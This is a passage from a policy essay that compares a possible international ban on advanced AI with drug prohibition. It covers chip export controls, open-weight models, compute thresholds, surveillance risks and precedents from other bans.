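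| January 2026 | case-by-case approval for some powerful chips sold to China | narrower |
| November 2026 | licences for rented access and for five more countries, but the 2025 plan and its controls on weights formally withdrawn | mostly wider |

Before January 2026 the US government presumed that it would refuse licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It then began reviewing applications individually, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The looser policy also added new checks. Chinese buyers must vet their own customers and keep blacklisted ones from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

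Evasion was probably not the only reason for the November rule. Morrison Foerster point out that the administration also expected intense scrutiny from Congress. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a trade expert who was surprised that Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It is also unclear how much of the earlier renting was illegal. Morrison Foerster consider the rule's claims about this open to challenge, so some of the "evasion" may have been companies choosing a lawful alternative.

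The November rule therefore supports the idea that evasion leads governments to extend a ban, but not that a ban only grows. Commercial interests got some of the controls reversed within months, and American chip makers have more political influence than drug traffickers. The rule also adds paperwork for exporters and data centres but gives police no new power to search homes or tap phones. Its effect will be hard to judge from official figures because, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) noted, BIS did not quantify the remote use it wanted to stop.

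### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so if a ban took effect tomorrow, people all over the world would already have copies of models nearly as capable as the best ones on sale. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

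Nobody can intercept copies of an AI model the way customs officers intercept drugs. A model with a trillion weights takes up between half a terabyte and a terabyte in common formats, so it fits on a portable hard drive, and it can also cross a border over an encrypted connection. Smugglers who lose a shipment of cocaine have to pay to replace it, but the owner of a seized hard drive can download the file again at almost no cost, and every other copy still works.

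The equipment needed to run a model is easier to control. A trillion-weight model is far too large for an ordinary home computer, but it would fit in the combined memory of 16 H100s, which the draft treaty lets anyone keep without monitoring. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using models that are already public, but they would try to stop people from greatly improving them. This is why the limit on post-training is a tenth of the limit on new training. An owner of 16 H100s would reach the post-training limit in about 73 days.

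## The argument from drugs to AI, premise by premise

People who see drug prohibition as a warning about AI can put their case in three premises:

1. Drug enforcement escalated partly because of certain features of the drug trade, such as strong demand, easy concealment and the lack of anyone to report the offence.
2. A ban on advanced AI would share those features.
3. No safeguard would reliably offset them.

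If all three are true, a ban on advanced AI would probably escalate too.

The argument is strong only if each premise is quite likely. Someone who gives the first premise a 70% chance, and each later one a 70% chance if the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all three are true at only 34%. For that combined chance to exceed 50%, each premise must have about an 80% chance. The conclusion could be true even if the argument is weak, because an AI ban could escalate for reasons unrelated to drugs, such as panic after an accident.

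The first premise is only partly right. The libertarian Cato Institute blames prohibition for expanded surveillance, civil forfeiture and militarised police, and the American record mostly supports that. But drug arrests and budgets stopped growing long ago, legislatures have cut many sentences, and countries under the same treaties punish drug offences very differently. Investigative powers, by contrast, grew and mostly stayed in place. It is therefore more defensible to argue that an AI ban would give police lasting new powers to search and monitor, without predicting what would happen to sentences and budgets.

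### Who has compared the two bans

Few people seem to have made this argument in print. Scholars looking for precedents for governing AI mostly turn to other kinds of treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the models scholars have used for new international institutions, including the bodies that oversee civil aviation and climate science, the physics laboratory CERN and various arms control agreements. The drug treaties are not on that list. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties the strongest precedents for binding rules.

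Most explicit comparisons with drugs are passing remarks in online discussions. One commenter wrote that people think of nuclear non-proliferation as a partial success, but that banning AI "might be closer to our drug war". The commenter argued that governments could easily find the big laboratories, but not small groups around the world improving downloaded models. They also thought prohibition had made cannabis stronger, and expected limits on chips to similarly speed up the search for more efficient software. But cannabis has also become stronger where it is legal, which weakens that part of the analogy.

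*What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (tsvibt, 2024) comes close to this argument without mentioning drugs. It compares a ban on AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can) with laws against hacking. Those laws probably deter some people, but tsvibt notes that "there's tons of piracy" anyway.

There is a larger literature on the risks of policing dangerous technology in general. In its best-known work, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, about 8,000 people worldwide would want to. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic outcome, governments would confiscate glass, pay informants, raid homes and monitor everyone's communications.

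The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some invention will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless states become extremely good at preventing dangerous acts by individuals and at settling conflicts with one another. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what preventing every such act might take. Everyone would wear a camera and microphone, and AI would monitor the recordings. He does not recommend this or judge overall whether such powers would be worth having, and he warns that building them in advance risks "turnkey totalitarianism".

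Bostrom's argument supports policing individuals in this way only under conditions that an AI ban might not meet. He treats a race to build superintelligence mainly as a problem of powerful competitors with reasons to take risks, and he doubts that watching citizens would help with such problems. Watching citizens matters when individuals can cause the disaster, which for AI would require training to become cheap. The argument also covers only conduct that nearly everyone condemns. Drug use never met that condition, and neither does building better AI, because large companies do it openly and governments encourage them.

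*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* replies that a world government with such powers would itself be a catastrophic risk. States have carried out many of the deadliest killings in history, and a state that had to stay in power indefinitely would have reason to crush dissent and acquire the most dangerous weapons. The essay accepts that closer oversight of a few technologies might help. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) also criticises Bostrom's paper, as an example of where uncritical thinking about security leads. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who want to destroy civilisation, though his main illustration is a character in a novel.

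These writers are arguing about how far a state should go to prevent a catastrophe, while the argument from drugs is about how far a state tends to go once it has banned something, whatever it first intended.

### How the two trades compare

The last column of the table shows whether each feature makes escalation more or less likely for an AI ban than it was for the drug ban.

| Feature | Drugs | Advanced AI | Escalation compared with drugs |
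|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 331 million users, many of whom keep buying when prices rise | companies and governments that want better models, and hundreds of millions of people who use existing ones | more likely |
| Number of offenders | millions of growers, smugglers and dealers | perhaps dozens of organisations while training is expensive, far more if it becomes cheap | less likely at first |
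| Concealability | a dose fits in a pocket | large data centres are easy to see, but small groups of chips and copied weights are not | less likely for large sites only |
| Supply concentration | farms and laboratories on several continents | one maker of the key machines and very few advanced chip factories | less likely |
| Substitutes | other drugs, such as fentanyl for heroin | better training methods, gaming chips, downloaded models | about as likely |
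| Complainants | almost none | no direct victim, but employees and rival companies may report a project | somewhat less likely |
| State involvement | corrupt officials, and a few governments that profit | governments that want AI for their economies and armies | less likely against citizens, more likely between states |
| Tolerance for a single failure | high, because one missed shipment changes little | very low, if one project could cause a catastrophe | much more likely |

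Adding up the rows would be misleading, because they differ in weight and some depend on others. Low tolerance for failure, for example, is far more dangerous to liberty when there are many possible offenders. If police have a 99% chance of stopping each illegal project, independently of the others, they have a 90% chance of stopping all of them when there are 10, a 37% chance when there are 100, and almost no chance when there are 1,000. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 1,000, they would need a 99.99% chance of stopping each one.

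No drug agency has come close to that rate or needed to. Governments have tolerated a large cocaine trade for decades because each shipment that gets through does limited harm. A government that believed a single illegal AI project could kill everyone would find failure much harder to tolerate, and might keep adding powers, whereas drug police eventually settled into a routine.

Demand for advanced AI is less like demand for drugs than it seems. A ban on heroin takes away a drug that users already depend on, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using today's models. Most users would lose only improvements they had never had. The pressure to cheat would come mainly from companies and governments that expected to gain from better models.

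Employees and rivals would also have more reason to report an illegal AI project than drug buyers and sellers have to report a deal. An engineer who believed the project might kill his family could go to the authorities, and a company that had obeyed the ban would want its rivals caught. But this depends on projects being large enough to have employees, since three friends with a rack of chips would be about as unlikely to report themselves as a dealer and a customer.

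### What happened to lawful users of drugs

AI's usefulness is supposedly a safeguard, since governments will have to keep the ban narrow if chips and models are valuable to hospitals, companies and scientists. The drug treaties are a test of this, because they also set up a licensing system to supply painkillers.

In 2017 the Lancet Commission on Palliative Care and Pain Relief, a group of researchers convened by the journal, examined how well that system worked. It estimated that more than 61 million people a year experienced serious suffering that palliative care could relieve. Countries received opioids equivalent to about 299 tonnes of morphine a year, of which low-income countries got 0.1 tonnes. India's supply met about 4% of its estimated need, while the United States received more than thirty times its estimated need.

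The gap persists in newer figures. The World Health Organization reported in 2023 that median morphine consumption was about 63 times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones. According to a 2025 update to the Lancet Commission's work, 73.5 million people had serious health-related suffering in 2021.

Drug control is only one cause of this inequality. Poor countries also lack doctors, clinics and training in pain relief. The commission estimated that closing the worldwide gap would cost only about $145 million a year at the lowest available prices, so the cost of the medicine is not the main obstacle.

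India provides more direct evidence, because its law changed on a known date. In 1985 parliament passed a strict narcotics act with minimum sentences of ten years for many offences, and hospitals needed several licences for each purchase of morphine. According to Human Rights Watch, medical use of morphine fell by 97%, from about 600 kilograms in 1985 to 18 kilograms in 1997. Many pharmacies and hospitals stopped stocking it. Parliament simplified the licensing in 2014.

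Patients who can get these drugs have lost some privacy. *The “New” Drug War* argues that American policymakers now use the language of public health while extending surveillance of certain drugs and the people who use them. Every American state keeps a database of prescriptions for controlled drugs. Oregon required a court order before police could search its database, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the Drug Enforcement Administration needed only an administrative subpoena.

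Drug bans also hindered scientists. Doctors studied LSD widely in the 1950s and early 1960s, but research on patients almost stopped for decades after governments banned it. Stricter rules for all drug trials, introduced at about the same time, account for some of the decline. The obstacles to cannabis research came more clearly from drug control. From 1968 to 2021, the University of Mississippi was the only lawful source of the plant for American researchers, who complained that its cannabis was unlike what people smoked. Researchers still need a separate registration to study a Schedule I drug, although the 2025 HALT Fentanyl Act simplified the process for some.

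Usefulness therefore protects some lawful users much better than others. American drug companies had lawyers and lobbyists, which most Indian cancer patients lacked, and the companies sold enormous quantities of prescription opioids under the same treaties that left those patients without morphine.

An AI ban might also treat lawful users unequally. Public Citizen, a consumer group cited in *The Closing Window* (2026), found that one in four federal lobbyists in Washington now works on AI. Large companies could probably win exemptions and afford the paperwork. A university in a poor country or a hobbyist with twenty chips would have much less influence, and cautious suppliers might refuse to sell to them.

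### Policing firms instead of people

Defenders of a ban have a good answer to much of this. Few companies can make advanced chips, and large data centres are easy to find, so governments could police both and leave ordinary users alone.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares compute with uranium. Both have safe and harmful uses and require large investments to produce, and inspectors can measure the quality of both. Nuclear inspectors monitor enrichment plants rather than search homes for uranium. An AI inspectorate could likewise monitor chip factories and a few hundred data centres.

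Another advantage of a compute threshold is that inspectors can apply it without judging anyone's intentions. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticises American controls for defining the most advanced AI by the size of a training run, and argues that what matters is how people use a model and what it does. This objection is fair if the aim is to catch exactly the dangerous models. But a ban on trying to build AGI would depend on what people believed and intended, and in drug conspiracy cases police often prove intent with informants and intercepted messages, which are much more intrusive than counting chips.

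Concentrated supply does not prevent smuggling. *The Closing Window* also cites a March 2026 case in which American prosecutors charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. If the charge is true, one insider can divert enough hardware for a very large data centre. But police had to investigate only one company and its customers to stop him, which is much less intrusive than searching homes.

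Governments would also need inspectors on site until automated checks improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that international plans depend on chips that measure their own computing and on cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules. Neither works well enough yet for a treaty.

### If training becomes cheap

The case for policing only firms depends on dangerous AI remaining expensive to train. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett argues that it will not. From an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, he suggests training human-level AI might eventually take about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Even if a treaty made chips ten times as expensive, further progress could bring the price back down in about a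 decade.

Better training methods would lower the cost further. Barnett thinks they come mostly from small experiments and published papers, so stopping them would mean policing "what is ordinarily considered free speech". He concludes that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he calls this uncertain.

His argument is weaker on hardware than on methods. MIRI's draft would also restrict research into better AI chips, so prices might not keep falling as they have in the past. The estimate based on the brain could also be wrong by a large factor. But training methods are improving fast enough that a limit of 10²⁴ operations could stop working within a few years.

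Nora Belrose predicts in *AI pause will likely backfire* that illegal laboratories will rent computing power from countries outside the ban, and that enforcement will get harder as hardware becomes smaller and cheaper. Such renting has already happened under the American chip controls.

In *Why a research ban?*, on their book's website, MIRI's leaders concede that if consumer hardware were enough to train powerful AI, preventive measures "would need to become onerous, and would fail more quickly". They therefore propose a ban on research, which would restrict a small number of people now to spare everyone else much harsher rules later.

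tsvibt gives a reason to think such a ban could work better than drug laws. Researchers generally want to publish and to believe that they are doing something good, so a ban would slow them down even if they could physically evade it. No cocaine dealer needs a journal to accept his work. This is a real difference between the two trades, but it matters less for researchers at companies that already keep their methods secret, and hardly at all once AI can do much of the research itself.

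Defenders of a ban reply that no government has an interest in cheating. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country gains from building AI that could wipe out humanity. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk in favour of a treaty, argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its builder too.

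The argument depends on what leaders believe. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also on the book's website, admits that a government might take the risk if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. MIRI's leaders think the evidence rules out such odds, but many experts disagree. Drug enforcement has a milder version of this problem, since not all governments that sign the treaties think every listed drug is worth fighting.

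### Two ways a ban could develop

In the narrower scenario, governments police only large data centres and the companies that supply them. In the wider one, training comes to need so little compute that privately owned chips are enough, and governments extend the ban to them. The table compares the two scenarios on the five dimensions of escalation. Its entries are conjectures based on the proposals and on how states have enforced other bans.

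| Dimension | Large data centres only | Privately owned chips too |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | some hundreds of sites, chip factories and distributors | home computers, gaming chips, downloaded models and research papers |
| Penalties | fines, lost licences, prison for executives who cheat | prison for keeping unregistered chips, and longer terms for training on them |
| Investigative powers | inspections, company audits, satellite images, electricity records | informants, undercover sales, home searches, monitoring of internet traffic |
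| Budget | an international inspectorate and national export offices | large police units in most countries |
| Force | sanctions, and possibly air strikes on hidden sites | the same, plus armed raids on homes and offices |

The narrower scenario might not cost much. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, has a regular budget of around €400 million a year. If 500 data centres each needed ten inspectors, and each inspector cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $1 billion a year, compared with the $19 billion that American drug enforcement cost in 2023.

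This scenario would still risk war, because a government might bomb another country's data centre. But most people would never meet an inspector, and the penalties would fall mainly on companies, which can defend themselves in court and in politics. The rules would probably expand as companies found loopholes, much as American chip controls spread from shipments to rented computing, but they could shrink when industry objected.

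In the wider scenario, police would face the same difficulties as in drug enforcement. Sixteen H100 chips use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a room of cannabis grow lamps. American police have long found such rooms from electricity records or, as in *Kyllo*, with heat sensors. Those methods would also pick up bakeries, pottery kilns and people using their chips lawfully.

False alarms would be far more common too. Suppose the inspectors' test catches 99% of offenders and wrongly flags 1% of innocent owners.

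| | Large data centres | Private owners |
|---|---|---|
| Number to check | 500 | 1,000,000 |
| Actual offenders | 5 | 100 |
| Offenders flagged | about 5 | 99 |
| Innocent owners flagged | about 5 | about 10,000 |

When police investigate data centres, about half of the suspects are guilty, but when they investigate private owners, about a hundred suspects are innocent for every offender. Bostrom thought that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each genuine plotter. Without such a disaster, people would be much less likely to accept that ratio, even if the innocent were only searched.

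Whether a ban stays narrow or widens depends mainly on four things:

- how quickly the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, and whether a research ban slows this down
- how many chips end up in unregistered hands before tracking begins
- whether governments respond to cheaper training by lowering the limit, or by giving up the ban
- whether the United States and China trust the inspections enough to keep cooperating

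A slowdown in research matters most, because without it the narrow ban may only be an early stage of the wide one. But a research ban itself requires some intrusive powers. Even if officials left private chips alone, they would have to decide which papers people may publish and monitor the work of particular scientists, so the narrow ban would be harsher for researchers than for people who own computers.

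Governments might also repeal the ban or stop enforcing it when it became too intrusive, as the United States did with alcohol. That would avoid a police state, though people who think a failed ban would mean extinction would consider it a disaster.

### Other bans ended differently

Someone who argues from a single precedent can reach almost any conclusion by choosing a precedent that supports it. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* draws on several, including US-Soviet arms agreements, the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, the biological and chemical weapons conventions, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. Its speaker concedes that the market for AI is much larger, and cites these precedents to show that such measures are not entirely new, rather than that they would be easy.

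| Ban | What happened to the activity | What happened to enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol in the United States, 1920–33 | continued on a large scale | voters repealed the ban |
| Nuclear weapons for most states, since 1970 | nine states have them | inspections, and attacks on Iraqi and Iranian sites |
| Chemical weapons, since 1997 | rare, though Syria used them | inspections of stockpiles and chemical plants |
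| Ozone-destroying chemicals, since 1989 | almost ended | smuggling grew, then faded |
| Exports of strong encryption from the United States | spread anyway | the government dropped most controls by 2000 |
| Human cloning | no confirmed births | few prosecutions |

Like drug prohibition, the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals at first led to smuggling. In the 1990s so much banned refrigerant came through Miami that officials reportedly ranked it second only to drugs among smuggled goods. But makers of refrigerators and air conditioners had more acceptable alternatives than heroin users have had. They could switch to other chemicals that worked about as well, so the black market shrank without a long campaign of raids.

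The nuclear case is closer than drug prohibition to a ban on large data centres. Non-proliferation has involved a great deal of force, including Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. The United States also invaded Iraq in 2003, partly over weapons that turned out not to exist. But governments directed this force at other states, and it did not lead them to search their own citizens' homes for uranium. Enforcing an AI ban this way could escalate abroad while leaving most people's privacy at home intact.

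Restrictions on encryption are closer to a ban on copying models, because anyone can copy software easily and secretly. The American government tried for years to restrict encryption, then largely gave up when businesses needed it and foreigners could write their own. This is evidence against the idea that governments always answer evasion with more policing. But officials never believed that one illegal copy could end civilisation, so they could give up without fearing such a disaster.

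Barnett offers research moratoriums as a different group of precedents. Biologists quickly lifted their 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, but Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out. A temporary AI pause could likewise become permanent, but that alone would not make it harsh, since bans on human cloning have lasted for decades without mass surveillance. However, cloning attracts few customers and little money, so its bans have never faced the pressure that an AI ban would.

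A fairer method is to choose precedents by how closely they resemble AI, before looking at how they turned out. By that test, nuclear weapons are the better precedent as long as dangerous training needs a large data centre. Drugs and encryption become better precedents as the equipment gets smaller, though the two suggest different outcomes.

### From lost liberties to lasting tyranny

Some opponents of an AI ban fear tyranny, a much worse outcome than wider search powers. Belrose argues that enforcing a ban would require a global government, which would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Barnett adds that the damage could outlast the ban, and points out that political attitudes in eastern Germany still reflect decades of communist rule. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* collects several predictions of this kind and argues that they are mistaken.

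The drug ban gives little support to the stronger fear, that an AI ban would bring down democracy, since no democracy has clearly fallen because of drug prohibition. A person can accept every premise of the argument from drugs and still expect an AI ban to leave elections and independent courts in place.

The drug ban also does not show that tyranny is impossible, because MIRI's draft has far stronger enforcement than the drug treaties. But the draft would not create a world government, and the rivalry between the United States and China on its council would make it hard for one ruler to control the whole system. That protection would disappear if one country became strong enough to enforce the ban alone.

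Surveillance would also be cheaper than it was for most of the drug war, when the high cost of wiretaps limited how many people police could listen to. Bostrom calculated that a government could watch everyone if AI brought the cost of monitoring one person down to about $140 a year. A ban on training new models would leave existing ones available for this monitoring.
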